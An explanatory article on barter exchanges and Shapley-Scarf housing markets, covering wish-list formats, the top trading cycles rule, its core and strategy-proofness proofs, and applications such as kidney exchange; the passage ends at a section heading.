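# Barter exchange with private wish lists: clearing rules, efficiency and the incentive to be honest

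## What a barter exchange is and what is asked of it

A barter exchange is a market in which people trade items for other items without using money. The simplest trade is a swap between two people, but swaps are hard to find because each person has to want what the other owns. Board Game Barrage Wiki's *Math Trading* has an example with three board game owners. Neilan owns Biblios and would prefer Feast for Odin, which Kellen owns. Kellen would prefer Innovation, which Mark owns, and Mark would prefer Biblios. No two of them can swap, because in each pair only one wants what the other has. But if Kellen gives Feast for Odin to Neilan, Mark gives Innovation to Kellen and Neilan gives Biblios to Mark, all three get the game they wanted.

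With hundreds of participants, nobody will find such rings by asking around, so an operator collects a wish list from each participant, works out who should get what, and announces the result. *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets*, by Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, lists services like this for books (Read It Swap It), DVDs (Peerflix) and holiday houses (Intervac), and a large American shoe exchange for people whose feet differ in size. Board-game players have run about ten exchanges a month on the website BoardGameGeek since 2006. They had offered more than 500,000 items in total by the time *Tropical Vertex-Disjoint Cycles of a Vertex-Colored Digraph* appeared in 2016.

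Kidney exchange is the case with the most at stake. A patient may have a relative or friend who is willing to give her a kidney but has the wrong blood or tissue type. Two such patients can trade donors if each one's donor is compatible with the other, and three can trade in a cycle. In the UK, NHSBT's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025) counts 120 transplants in two-way cycles and 172 in three-way cycles between April 2021 and March 2025. Another 518 came from chains, which start with a donor who asks for nothing in return. In the United States, the National Kidney Registry, which arranges paired donations, facilitated 1,744 transplants in 2024.

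### Participants, items and arrows

The formal model goes back to 1974, when Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf described what the survey *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* calls a housing market. Each of n participants brings one item and will accept at most one in return. Each has preferences over all the items, including her own, and participants cannot use money to make up a difference in value.

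A participant in this model cares only about the item she receives, not about who gets her own item or how many other people the trade involves. This is a real simplification. Emek and Shpiro (2024) point out in *Barter Exchange with Bounded Trading Cycles* that when two families swap holiday homes, each stays in the home of the family staying in theirs. Many people would probably prefer that to trading in a longer ring of strangers.

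Such a market is usually drawn with one dot for each participant and an arrow from her to the owner of every item she would take. Abraham and colleagues draw a market of five: participant 1 would take 2's item; 2 would take 1's or 3's; 3 would take 2's or 4's; 4 would take 3's or 5's; and 5 would take only 1's. A trade is a ring of arrows that leads back to where it began, and the operator may pick several rings as long as no participant is in two of them. If the operator lets 2 and 3 swap, then 1, 4 and 5 cannot trade. If 1 swaps with 2 and 3 swaps with 4, only 5 is left out. All five can trade in the ring that runs from 1 through 2, 3, 4 and 5 back to 1.

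An operator who looks only at rings misses no possible reassignment, because every reassignment splits into separate rings. To see this, we start at participant 1 and go to the owner of the item she receives, then to the owner of the item that person receives, and so on. Since the number of participants is finite, this walk must eventually return to someone it has already visited. The first person it revisits must be participant 1. If it were someone in the middle, say participant 4, two different people would be receiving 4's only item. The participants on the walk therefore form a ring. We then set them aside and repeat the process with those who are left until everyone is in a ring, counting a participant who keeps her own item as a ring of one.

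In Emek and Shpiro's mathematical formulation, a reassignment is a bijection π from participants to participants, where π(i) = j means that i receives j's item. Every such bijection breaks up into disjoint cycles. Cycles with at least two members are called trading cycles, and the length of a cycle is the number of participants in it. A clearing rule ("mechanism" in the literature) is a procedure that turns the submitted wish lists into a reassignment, and so determines which disjoint cycles to carry out.

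### Ranked, tied and yes/no lists

What the operator can choose sensibly depends on what she asks the participants to write down.

A ranked wish list puts the items in strict order from best to worst, and everything below the participant's own item is unacceptable to her. The list doesn't show how strong her preferences are, so someone who slightly prefers 3's item to 2's and someone who strongly prefers it can submit identical lists. A participant who is indifferent between two items cannot say so and has to invent a preference. Sandholtz and Tai (2025), in *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences*, call strict preferences a strong assumption for this reason. Their example is student housing at UC Berkeley, where applicants rank their five favourite combinations of housing complex and floor plan. Applicants cannot rank one room above another with the same plan in the same complex,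 and presumably few have a preference between them.

Unlike a strict list, a tied list lets a participant rank several items equally, with other items above or below them. Of the three forms, it is the closest to how people think about their options, though it still doesn't show how strongly they prefer one item to another. The operator also has more to decide, because a participant who is equally happy with two items could belong to either of two rings.

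A yes/no list is a set of acceptable items. Receiving any one of them is worth 1 to the participant, and keeping her own is worth 0. Board-game traders use lists like this. *What the heck is a math trade?* (2008) gives the example of an owner who would trade item 57 for any of items 22, 34, 119 or 576. Such a list treats all acceptable items as equally good, which is harmless only if the differences among them are small. Emek and Shpiro think this assumption is reasonable for holiday homes, because people will probably leave a home off the list unless it fits their needs perfectly. Abraham and colleagues adopt it for kidneys, reasoning that a patient's chance of survival does not depend on which compatible donor she gets.

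The UK figures give some reason to doubt that last point. Of the 1,897 pairs that NHSBT included in its matching runs between April 2019 and March 2025, 286 were already compatible. A patient in such a pair has a kidney she can use, so she gains from joining only if she might get a better one, though she may also want to help others. She is choosing between a good kidney and a possibly better one, which a scale of 0 and 1 describes poorly.

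### Tests of an outcome

An assignment is individually rational if nobody ends up with an item she likes less than her own. Without this guarantee, people who join the exchange risk ending up worse off. For example, if the operator ran the board-game ring backwards, Neilan would get Innovation, Kellen would get Biblios and Mark would get Feast for Odin, and all three would like their new game less than the one they gave up.

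Individual rationality can rule out almost every allocation. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, consider a ring of n participants in which each ranks the next one's item first and her own second. Of the n! ways to hand out the items (more than 3.6 million for ten participants), only two are individually rational. Either everyone gets the next participant's item or everyone keeps her own. This is because if one participant keeps her item, the person who wanted it will accept only her own, so she keeps hers too. The same then holds for whoever wanted that person's item, and so on around the ring.

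Individual rationality does not rule out the outcome in which nobody trades, but Pareto efficiency does. An assignment is Pareto efficient if no other assignment would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Leaving the three board-game owners with their own games fails this test because the ring would make all three better off. Pair efficiency is a weaker requirement, which is met if no two participants would both gain by swapping the items they were assigned. Leaving the owners with their own games is pair efficient because no two of them want to swap, so an operator who looked only for swaps would miss the ring.

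The core is more demanding. An assignment is in the core if no group of participants could do better by trading only their own original items among themselves, where "better" means that at least one member gains and none loses. A group of one that could do better alone is a failure of individual rationality, and if the group is everybody it is a failure of Pareto efficiency, so a core assignment passes both of those tests. The converse is false, and four participants are enough to show it:

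| Participant | Acceptable items, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2's item, 3's item, her own |
| 2 | 1's item, 4's item, her own |
| 3 | 1's item, her own |
| 4 | 2's item, her own |

Suppose the operator has 1 swap with 3 and 2 swap with 4. Everybody gets something she prefers to her own item. The assignment is also Pareto efficient, because 3 and 4 get their first choices, and 1 and 2 could do better only by taking those items from 3 and 4. But it is outside the core, because 1 and 2 would both have got their first choice if they had stayed away and swapped with each other.

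The only core assignment here is the swap between 1 and 2, which leaves 3 and 4 with what they brought, so two people trade instead of four. An operator who wants as many trades as possible would therefore clear this market differently from one who wants no group to regret having joined, even if both knew everyone's true wishes.

### Why honesty is a design problem

The operator does not know what each participant wants. She can verify ownership by asking for a photograph of the game, proof that the family has the use of the house, or a blood test from the donor, but she has no comparable way to verify a wish list. In kidney exchange, laboratory tests settle part of the question, because blood and tissue type limit which kidneys a patient can take. For books and holiday homes, the wish list is whatever the participant chooses to write.

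Every test in the previous section therefore has a weakness, because the operator can apply it only to the lists she receives. Suppose two participants would each accept the other's item, but each leaves it off their list in the hope of getting something better. If nothing better turns up, neither trades, and the outcome looks efficient to the operator even though both would have gained from swapping. Ekici (2011) makes the general point that asking whether a rule selects a desirable outcome means little unless one also asks whether the rule leads people to report truthfully.

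A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can do better by submitting a false list, whatever the others submit. Computer scientists usually call such a rule truthful. A rule that arranges as many trades as possible and, where there is a choice, favours whoever registered first is not strategy-proof. Suppose participant 1 would take 2's item or 3's but prefers 2's, while 2 and 3 both want only 1's item. Only one swap can happen. If 3 registered before 2, an honest participant 1 gets 3's item, her second choice. If she deletes 3's item from her list, the only possible trade is with 2, and she gets her first choice.

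Under a strategy-proof rule, a participant cannot gain by lying, whatever the others submit. She can therefore submit her true list without guessing what other people want or whether they are being honest.

Besides leaving items out, a participant could lie by listing items in the wrong order or adding items she does not want. Adding unwanted items is riskier, since she may receive one. Emek and Shpiro, who work with yes/no lists, first assume that nobody does this. They then show how to drop the assumption by adding an arbitrarily small amount of randomness to the rule.

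### What the operator has to decide

The operator chooses the form of the wish list first, because it determines what she can know. She then needs a clearing rule that suits it. For ranked lists, the standard rule is top trading cycles. Each person points to the owner of her favorite remaining item, everyone in a ring trades and leaves, and the rest repeat the process. For yes/no lists, the usual aim is for as many people as possible to trade.

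If the lists allow ties, she must also decide how to choose between items that a participant rates equally. A simple method is to break ties by an order fixed in advance and then treat the lists as strict, but Sandholtz and Tai warn that in general this can sacrifice Pareto efficiency.

A length cap k limits the number of participants in one trading cycle. Long cycles are fragile because one person who drops out can spoil the trade for everyone in the cycle. But a cap can also prevent trades. In the ring of n participants that Ekici and Yenmez describe, any cap below n leaves everyone with what they brought.

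The last decision is what to tell the participants. Even under a strategy-proof rule, people may submit false lists if they do not understand the rule or do not believe what the operator tells them about it. A rule can also be dropped because it is hard to explain. Sandholtz and Tai quote the economist Pathak on the Recovery School District in New Orleans, which assigned school places by top trading cycles and switched to another rule after one year, partly because top trading cycles was harder to explain.

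## Clearing ranked lists with top trading cycles

Top trading cycles (TTC) needs a strict ranking from every participant. The operator then works in rounds:

1. Draw an arrow from each participant to the owner of the item she ranks highest among those still on the market. If that is her own item, the arrow leads back to herself.
2. Find the rings of arrows, and give each person in a ring the item she is pointing at. Someone who points at herself is a ring of one and keeps her item.
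3. Remove everyone in a ring from the market, along with their items.
4. If anyone is left, go back to step 1.

A ring always exists in step 2. Everyone has an arrow, so a walk along the arrows can always continue and, as in the previous section, must eventually reach someone it has already passed. The arrows from that person onwards form a ring. This time the walk doesn't have to return to its starting point, because several people can point at the same owner.

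Two different rings never overlap. Each participant has only one arrow, so two rings that shared a participant would also share every participant after that, and would be the same ring. The operator can therefore carry out all the rings in a round together. She can also clear them one at a time in any order with the same outcome, as *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (2019) notes. A postponed ring stays intact because each member's favourite item belongs to someone in the ring, so it stays on the market until the ring trades.

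At least one person leaves in every round, so n participants need at most n rounds. They need all n if everyone ranks the items identically. In the first round, everyone points at the owner of the best item, who points at herself and leaves with it. The same happens with the next-best item in each later round, so nobody trades.

Shapley and Scarf published this rule in 1974, in the paper that introduced the housing market, but they credited it to the mathematician David Gale. They had already proved that a core assignment always exists, using Scarf's general theorem about cooperative games. Klaus (2024), in *Characterizing the top trading cycles rule for housing markets with lexicographic preferences*, quotes Scarf's recollection that he had wanted an example whose core he could show to be non-empty with his theorem and "not by any other method". After he gave a talk about it at Berkeley,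 Gale told him that he thought he had another argument. Scarf later wrote to Gale, with mock regret, that "there is nothing wrong with your argument". Sobel (2009), in *ReGale*, a review of Gale's work, describes the argument as elementary and constructive. Its being constructive matters more to an operator, because it gives her a way to find the assignment.

### An example with six participants

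In this market o3 stands for participant 3's item, and each list stops at the participant's own item.

| Participant | Wish list, best first | Leaves in round | Receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | o3, o2, o1 | 2 | o2 |
| 2 | o4, o5, o1, o2 | 2 | o5 |
| 3 | o4, o3 | 1 | o4 |
| 4 | o3, o4 | 1 | o3 |
| 5 | o3, o1, o5 | 2 | o1 |
| 6 | o5, o6 | 3 | o6 |

In round one, participants 1, 4 and 5 point at 3, participants 2 and 3 point at 4, and 6 points at 5. A walk from 6 goes to 5, 3, 4 and back to 3. So 3 and 4 form a ring, and it is the only one. They swap items and leave.

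Three of the remaining four have now lost their first choice. In round two, participant 1 points at 2, who points at 5, who points back at 1, making a ring of three. Participant 1 gets o2, 2 gets o5 and 5 gets o1. Participant 6 also points at 5, but nobody points at 6.

In round three only person 6 remains. The item she wanted is gone, so she points at herself and keeps o6. Overall, two people got their first choice, three got their second and one kept her own item.

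### Why nobody loses and no improvement remains

TTC is individually rational because a participant's own item stays on the market until she leaves, which happens when her ring trades. In every round she can point at her own item, so she never points at one she likes less, and the item she receives is one she pointed at.

To prove Pareto efficiency, suppose that another assignment makes nobody worse off than TTC does. Everyone who left in round one got their first choice, and since the rankings are strict, any other item would be worse for them. They must therefore get the same items in the other assignment. Everyone who left in round two got their favorite of the items that remained after round one. Any item they prefer went to someone who left in round one and who keeps it in the other assignment, so those who left in round two must also get the same items. The same argument applies to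 each later round, so the other assignment is identical to the TTC assignment and makes nobody better off.

In the example, no one can get a better item without making someone else worse off. Participants 1 and 5 would both rather have o3, but 4 has it as her first choice. Participant 2 would rather have o4, which is 3's first choice. Participant 6 would rather have o5, but 2 could then improve on her own item only by taking o1 from 5 or o4 from 3.

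### The only assignment in the core

An assignment is in the core if no group can do better by trading only its own original items, which is a stronger condition than efficiency. Roth and Postlewaite (1977) proved in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods* that when rankings are strict, the core contains exactly one assignment, and TTC finds it.

The first part shows that every other assignment is outside the core. If an assignment differs from TTC's, we can go through the TTC rounds in order until we reach a ring in which someone receives a different item. Everyone who left in an earlier round has the same item in both assignments, so the ring's members cannot have any of those items in the other assignment. TTC gives each member her favorite of the remaining items, so the other assignment gives none of them anything better and at least one of them something worse.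 But the members own every item they trade under TTC, so they could have traded among themselves instead, leaving at least one of them better off and none worse off.

We still have to show that no group can object to the TTC assignment itself. Suppose a group could trade its own items so that at least one member gains and none loses. Among the members who gain, let Anna be one who left earliest. The item she gains must have left the market in an earlier round than she did, since otherwise she would have pointed at it. Its owner, Beth, must belong to the group, because the group trades only its members' items. Beth left before Anna, so she does not gain. She doesn't lose either, so with strict rankings she receives the same item as under TTC.

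That item belongs to the next person in Beth's ring, who must therefore be in the group too. She left in the same round as Beth, so she also receives the same item as before, and so does everyone else in the ring. One of them receives Beth's item, so Anna cannot have it. Therefore, no such group exists.

In the six-participant market, for example, participant 1 would like to form a group that gets her o3. She needs participant 3 to join, but 3 already has her favourite item, o4, and will join only if 4 does. Participant 4 will then insist on o3, so participant 1 still cannot get it.

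Shapley and Scarf used a looser definition of the core, in which a group objects only if every member would gain. Roth and Postlewaite used a market of three from the 1974 paper to show its flaw. Participant 1 likes 3's item best and 2's item second. Participant 2 wants only 1's item, and 3 wants only 2's. If 1 and 2 swap, the outcome passes the looser test. A ring of all three would give everyone her first choice, but 2 already has hers and so would not gain. After the swap, however, 1 holds the item that 3 wants and 3 holds the item that 1 wants most, so both would gain by trading. The stricter definition rules out the original swap, but when lists contain ties, there may be no assignment that satisfies it.

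When the lists are strict, the core contains only one outcome, so an operator who promises a core outcome has no discretion over the result. She cannot favour a friend, a long-standing member or someone with an urgent need.

### Prices without money

We can describe the same assignment as the result of a market with prices. Suppose the operator puts a price on each item, and each participant sells her own item and spends the proceeds on the best item she can afford. The prices are competitive if exactly one participant buys each item.

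*Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods* (Roth 1982) explains how to get such prices from TTC. Items that leave in the same round have the same price, and items that leave in earlier rounds cost more. In the example we could set the price of o3 and o4 at 3, the price of o1, o2 and o5 at 2, and the price of o6 at 1. Participant 1 sells her item for 2. She would like o3 but it costs 3, so she buys o2. Participant 2 can't afford o4 and buys o5, and participant 5 can't afford o3 and buys o1. Participant 6 has 1 to spend and her favourite item costs 2, so she buys back her own.

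This works in general because any item a participant prefers to the one she got must have left before she did, or she would have pointed at it. The preferred item therefore costs more than her own. The item she got came from her own ring, so it has the same price as the one she sold.

Conversely, any competitive prices lead to the TTC assignment. The owners of the most expensive items can afford anything, so each buys her first choice. Only they can afford those items, and every item must be sold, so they must be buying from one another. They therefore trade in rings of first choices, as in round one. We then remove them and apply the same reasoning to the most expensive items among the rest. The market thus has a single competitive outcome that anyone can work out with pencil and paper, which is unusual. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) argues for using this model to introduce economics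 undergraduates to consumer theory.

Only the order of the prices matters, so 300, 200 and 100 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1. A high price also doesn't mean that an item is popular. If two more people joined the example and each wanted only the other's item, they would swap in round one. Their items would get the top price under Roth's scheme, even if nobody else wanted them.

Still, the operator can use the prices to explain the result to a disappointed participant. If participant 1 asks why she didn't get o3, the operator can tell her that her own item, o1, could not buy it. The two people who left in round one both preferred something else to o1.

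If other participants move someone's item up their lists and nothing else changes, she ends up with the same item as before or a better one. Biró and co-workers proved this, as Schlotter, Biró and Fleiner (2021) report in *The core of housing markets from an agent's perspective*. Suppose participant 2 in the example sees better photographs of o6 and puts it just above o5. Round one is the same as before. In round two, 1 points at 2, 2 points at 6, 6 points at 5, and 5 points at 1. All four trade, and 6 gets her first choice. This matters to an operator who wants good items in the exchange, because participants need not worry that bringing a better item will leave them worse off.

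### How a program finds the cycles

*Pareto optimality in house allocation problems*, by Abraham, Cechlárová and colleagues, describes a faster method than redrawing all the arrows after every round, which repeats a lot of work. The program keeps a pointer from each participant to the first item on her list that is still available. Items never return to the market, so the pointer only moves down the list. The program follows the pointers from one person to the next and keeps the path in memory. When the path reaches someone already on it, the program has found a ring. It records the trade, marks the items as gone and carries on from the last person still on the path. If the ring has used up the whole path, the program starts again from anyone who is left.

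In the example, a program that starts with participant 1 goes from 1 to 3, from 3 to 4 and from 4 back to 3, so it records the swap between 3 and 4. Participant 1 is still on the path, and her pointer moves from o3 to o2, which leads to 2. Participant 2's pointer skips o4 and leads to 5, and 5's pointer skips o3 and leads back to 1, so the program records the ring of three. It then starts with 6, skips o5 and reaches her own item, which she keeps. In total, the program reads 10 of the 16 list entries.

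Since no pointer moves backwards, the running time is O(m), meaning that it grows in proportion to m, the total number of entries in the lists. If 1,000 participants each rank 20 items above their own, there are 21,000 entries, which is trivial work for an ordinary computer. Schlotter and colleagues extend the method, still in linear time, to participants who cannot compare some of the items.

It is harder to speed up the calculation by dividing it among many processors, because who points at whom in one round depends on who left in earlier rounds. *Parallel and Distributed Algorithms for the housing allocation Problem* (2019) proves that finding the core assignment is CC-hard, meaning at least as hard as a family of problems for which no fast parallel method is known. A fast randomised parallel method does exist for finding some assignment that is individually rational and Pareto efficient,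 so the difficulty comes from requiring the core assignment. I don't expect an exchange of books or holiday homes ever to be large enough for this to matter.

Allowing money can make the problem much harder. *The Computational Complexity of the Housing Market* (2024) deals with a general model, also due to Gale, in which participants can pay each other and their preferences can depend on money in complicated ways. Finding an equilibrium in that model is in the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

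### What the rule does not aim at

TTC cannot find a trade for a participant whose item nobody wants. Participant 6 kept o6 because it was on no one else's list, and no other clearing rule could have helped her without forcing an unwanted item on somebody. But TTC can also leave out participants who could have traded. In the previous section's market of four, it has participants 1 and 2 swap and leaves out 3 and 4, although all four could have traded.

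The loss can be much larger than that. Suppose there are 100 participants. Participant 1 wants only 2's item. Participant 2 likes 1's item best but would also take 3's. Participants 3 to 99 each want only the next person's item, and participant 100 wants only 1's. All 100 could trade in a single ring that gives 2 her second choice and everyone else their first. Under TTC, 1 and 2 swap in round one. Participant 100 can then no longer get 1's item, so she keeps her own, which forces 99 to keep hers, and so on back to 3. Two people trade instead of 100, and only participant 2 is better off than she would be in the ring.

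Participant 2 might only slightly prefer 1's item to 3's, while some of the other 98 badly needed a trade. The operator of a board game exchange might accept this outcome in return for a predictable rule, but it would be very hard to defend when the items are kidneys.

The ring of 100 is individually rational and Pareto efficient, and it passes Shapley and Scarf's looser test for the core. Participant 2 would like to leave the ring and swap with 1, but 1 gets the same item either way and so does not gain. An operator might therefore adopt the looser test and pick the passing assignment in which the most participants trade. Cechlárová and Repiský proved that finding this assignment is NP-hard, so in practice no known method is fast on every large market. Schlotter and colleagues showed that approximation doesn't help much either. With n participants, any algorithm can trivially guarantee a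 result within a factor of n of the largest possible number of traders, but guaranteeing a factor of, for example, n to the power 0.99 is already NP-hard. Their model allows participants to leave some items uncompared, and these are worst cases, so a particular exchange might be much easier to solve.

A larger problem is that such a rule is not strategy-proof. If participant 2 expects the operator to choose the ring of 100, she can delete 3's item from her list so that her swap with 1 is the only possible trade. She has no need to do this under TTC.

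## Checking that an honest list is the best list

Roth's 1982 proof that TTC is strategy-proof relies on the order in which people leave the market. Much the same reasoning applies to lies by groups, swaps outside the exchange and attempts to make an item more attractive.

### Why a false list never helps

Suppose Anna would leave in round four if she submitted her true list, so the rings that leave in the first three rounds do not include her. If she submits a false list instead, only her own arrow changes, so all the round-one rings still form. Her new arrow may create an extra ring, but the order of clearing does not affect the outcome, so we can clear the original rings first. That leaves the same people as in the honest case, so the original round-two rings also form, and then the round-three rings.

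The items that left before round four therefore go to the same people whatever Anna submits, and she can only get one of the others. With her true list, she points at her favourite of these in round four and receives it, so no false list can get her anything better.

Anna might still worry that she will lose her second choice while she waits for a popular item. Roth's proof covers this too. Suppose that in round one Beth points at Anna, and Carol points at Beth. As long as Anna stays in the market, so does her item, so Beth keeps pointing at Anna and cannot leave without her. Beth's item therefore stays too, and Carol keeps pointing at Beth. Anna could have had Carol's item in round one by pointing at Carol, and she can still get it that way in round four.

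Suppose the operator leaves Anna's list unopened and clears rings that do not involve her until none are left. Following the arrows from anyone who remains now leads to Anna, because otherwise it would lead to another ring. She can get any remaining item by pointing at it, because the arrows from its owner lead back to her and complete a ring. So the other people's lists determine which items she can get, and she gets the one she ranks highest.

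In the six-participant market of the previous section, participant 5 got o1, her second choice, and would have preferred o3. Participants 3 and 4 swap whatever she submits. After that, 1 points at 2, and both 2 and 6 point at 5, so the items within her reach are o1, o2, o6 and her own. She could try several lies:

- She lists only o3, hoping that this will force the operator to find it for her. In round two she points at herself and keeps o5, while 1 and 2 swap.
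- She puts o4 first, because 3 wants it and she wants something from 3. Participants 3 and 4 still swap in round one, and she gets o1 as before.
- She puts o2 first. She gets it in round two, but she likes it less than her own item.

Participant 6 kept her own item, o6, but would have preferred o5. Nobody else lists o6, so the other five participants all leave in rings without her. She would still keep o6 even if she added every item in the market to her list.

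Some other markets have no such rule. In the marriage problem, members of one group pair off with members of another, and both sides have preferences. Roth showed that no strategy-proof rule for this problem always produces an outcome in the core.

### When several people lie together

Strategy-proofness does not stop a group from gaining by agreeing on its lists in advance. Suppose an operator always leaves participant 1 with her own item, and lets 2 and 3 swap only if both want to and 1's list contains at least one item. No participant can gain by lying on her own. But if 1 doesn't want anything, she can list any item, which lets 2 and 3 swap and leaves her no worse off.

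A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change someone else's item by changing her list unless her own item changes too. Unlike the rule in this example, TTC is non-bossy, because Anna's list affects the others only through the item she takes from those within her reach. If two lists get her the same item, they complete the same ring and leave the same people behind, so everyone else gets the same item under both.

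A rule is group strategy-proof if no group can misreport together so that at least one member gains and none loses. For strict rankings, this is equivalent to being both strategy-proof and non-bossy. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (Klaus, 2026) credits this result to Pápai and Alva. To prove that a strategy-proof and non-bossy rule is group strategy-proof, suppose that a group submits false lists and none of its members loses. For each member, we form a third list by taking her true list and moving the item she gets when the group lies to the top.

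We start from the false lists and let the members switch to their third lists one at a time. The first to switch keeps her item. If she didn't, a person whose true list was the third list could get her first choice by submitting the false one, and the rule would not be strategy-proof. Because the rule is non-bossy, everybody else keeps their item too. The same is true of each later switch, so the third lists lead to the same outcome as the false ones.

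We start from the true lists and make the same switches. If the item a member moves to the top is the one she gets by being honest, she keeps it for the reason just given. If it is a better item, she can't get it by moving it up, because that would be a successful lie by one person. She can't get a different item either, because the order of the remaining items hasn't changed, so she would gain either by switching or by switching back, and strategy-proofness rules out both. Her item therefore stays the same, and by non-bossiness so does everyone else's. The third lists thus produce both the honest outcome and the outcome of the lie, so the two outcomes are the same and nobody gained.

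### An error in the first proof

Bird published the first proof that TTC is group strategy-proof in 1984, using a different argument. Forty years later, Sandholtz and Tai (2024), in *Group incentive compatibility in a market with indivisible goods*, showed that it contained an error. Bird had claimed that a participant can get a better item than honest lists would give her only if someone from an earlier ring changes her list in a particular way. That person must rank an item from the gainer's ring, or from a later one, above the item she herself would get under honest lists. Sandholtz and Tai found a market of four in which this is false:

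| Participant | True wish list | Receives if all are honest | Receives if 2 puts o1 first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | o2, o1 | o2 | o2 |
| 2 | o3, o2 | o3 | o1 |
| 3 | o1, o4, o3 | o1 | o4 |
| 4 | o3, o4 | o4 | o3 |

With honest lists, 1, 2 and 3 trade in a ring and 4 keeps her own item. If 2 falsely ranks o1 first, she swaps with 1, and 3 swaps with 4. Participant 4 gains, but o1 came from 2's own ring, not from 4's or a later one.

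The repair is to allow for items from the liar's own ring as well, and the rest of Bird's main argument then works. The member of the lying group who would leave first under honest lists can gain only if someone from an earlier ring lies. Nobody in the group leaves before her, so she does not gain.

This still leaves the possibility that some members gain and the rest lose nothing. Bird treated this case as an immediate corollary, but Sandholtz and Tai thought it needed a proof and supplied one. They show that whenever a member of the group gains, another member who would have left in an earlier ring gets a worse item than she would have got by being honest. In the example this is participant 2, who gives up her first choice for an item she likes less than her own. The theorem did not depend on Bird's proof, since Moulin and Pápai had published others in 1995 and 2000.

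Group strategy-proofness does not protect an exchange against bribes. Participant 4 could pay participant 2 to rank o1 first, and if the payment were large enough, both would be happy with the result. The operator would see nothing unusual in the lists.

### Swapping before or after the exchange

Participants can also try to influence the result by changing who owns what. Fujinaka and Wakayama (2023), in *Endowments-swapping-proof house allocation with feasibility constraints*, give the example of two kidney patients who swap donors before the exchange, through a fake marriage or adoption, to get better kidneys.

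Under TTC, two people cannot both gain in this way. Suppose Anna and Beth swap items beforehand, and that without the swap Anna would have left no later than Beth. The rings that leave before Anna then contain neither of them nor their items. *Characterizing TTC via endowments-swapping-proofness and truncation-proofness* (Coreno and Feng, 2025) shows that these rings still form after the swap. Without the swap, Anna already gets her favourite of the items left after those rings leave, so she cannot gain. *Endowments-swapping-proof house allocation* (Fujinaka and Wakayama, 2018) proved that TTC is the only individually rational and strategy-proof rule with this property.

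If Anna and Beth would have left in the same round, their swap doesn't change the final allocation. This follows from a theorem in *Inverting Top Trading Cycles* (2026) about which starting allocations lead to the same result. It also fits the prices in the previous section, because the two items have the same price, so swapping them doesn't let either owner buy anything new.

However, one of the two can gain while the other loses nothing. Fujinaka and Wakayama's example has three participants. Participant 1 likes o3 best, then o2, then her own item. Participant 2 wants only o3, and 3 likes o1 best, then o2, then her own. Normally 1 and 3 swap and 2 keeps o2. If 2 and 3 swap before the exchange, 2 keeps o3, and 3 trades o2 to participant 1 for o1. Participant 2 now gets her first choice and 3 still gets o1, but 1 gets her second choice instead of her first. Fujinaka and Wakayama prove that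 every individually rational clearing rule sometimes allows this.

A ban on early swaps wouldn't protect participant 1 either. Participant 3 could submit an empty list and keep o3, while 2 lists only o1 and gets it by swapping with 1. Then 2 and 3 trade o1 for o3 in private, and all three end up with the same items as after the early swap. Participant 3 risks being left with o3 if 2 doesn't keep to the plan. Fujinaka and Wakayama (2024), in *Reallocation-proofness in object reallocation problems with single-dipped preferences*, study lies of this kind, in which two participants misreport and then swap what they receive. Under TTC the two cannot both gain from this, because the rings that leave before either of them does will form no matter what the two submit.

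### Bringing a better item

As mentioned in the previous section, a participant under TTC never loses when others move her item up their lists. A kidney patient, for example, would not end up worse off by finding a younger donor or registering a second one. Biró, Klijn and colleagues (2021) prove the general result in *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* by going through three cases, but the idea of items within reach gives a shorter proof.

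Suppose Beth moves Anna's item up her list. As before, we clear the rings that do not involve Anna, using Beth's new list. Anna's item is on the market throughout, so if Beth leaves in one of these rings, she must be pointing at an item she ranks above Anna's even on the new list. On her old list, that item was also her favourite of those still on the market, so the same ring forms.

Everyone who leaves without Anna under the new list would therefore also have left without her under the old one. So every item that was within Anna's reach still is, and others may now be too. If several people move her item up, we can apply the argument to one person at a time.

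This is not true of every sensible rule. Biró and colleagues give an example with four kidney patients in which the operator arranges as many transplants as possible. At first, the most the operator can arrange is three, in a ring of patients 1, 2 and 3 that gives patient 3 the donor she prefers, donor 1. Then patient 4 has a treatment that makes donor 3 compatible with her. The operator can now arrange four transplants by having patient 1 swap with 2 and patient 3 swap with 4. Patient 3 gets donor 4, whom she likes less, only because her own donor became useful to another patient. The same thing can happen if patient 3 brings a second donor who is compatible with patient 4, in which case she would do better not to bring the second donor. In simulations of markets that resemble kidney programmes, Biró and colleagues found far fewer cases of this kind under core-based rules than under rules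 that maximise the number of transplants.

### What these guarantees assume

The proofs cover a single exchange. If the operator runs another one next month, participant 5 might delete o1 from her list, keep her own item and wait for another copy of o3. The shorter list is honest if she prefers keeping her item to taking o1, since her item's value to her includes the chance of a later trade. But she might also submit a false list this month to influence who is still looking for a trade next month, and strategy-proofness within one exchange does not rule that out.

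The proofs also assume that everyone brings exactly one item, because a participant with several may gain by hiding some. They require strict rankings too. *Top Trading Cycles with Indifferences under Matroid Constraints* (2026) reports that once lists may contain ties, no rule is both Pareto efficient and group strategy-proof in the sense used here. The proofs also require that rings can be any length. Fujinaka and Wakayama show that with any cap below the number of participants, no individually rational rule can always prevent two people from both gaining by an early swap. Biró and colleagues show that with a cap of three or more, a participant whose item becomes more popular can end up worse off, even if the operator always picks a core assignment.

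Participants must also not care who receives their items, which is doubtful for holiday homes. Suppose the six participants are exchanging houses, and 5 would much rather lend hers to her friend 6 than to a stranger. If she ranks the houses honestly, she gets o1 and her house goes to 2. If she puts o6 first, she swaps with her friend, even though she likes o6 less than her own house.

In her 2024 paper, Klaus shows that TTC is still strategy-proof if everyone cares first about which house she receives, and considers who gets her own house only when comparing outcomes that give her the same one. But no rule can be individually rational, pair efficient and strategy-proof if some participants may care first about who gets their house.

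## What any other rule gives up

TTC is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof, but it can leave out people who could have traded. Ma (1994), in *Strategy-proofness and the strict core in a market with indivisibilities*, proved that TTC is the only clearing rule with all three properties if participants have strict rankings and any ranking is possible. Under those conditions, any rule that arranges more trades lacks at least one of the three properties.

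### Why there is only one such rule

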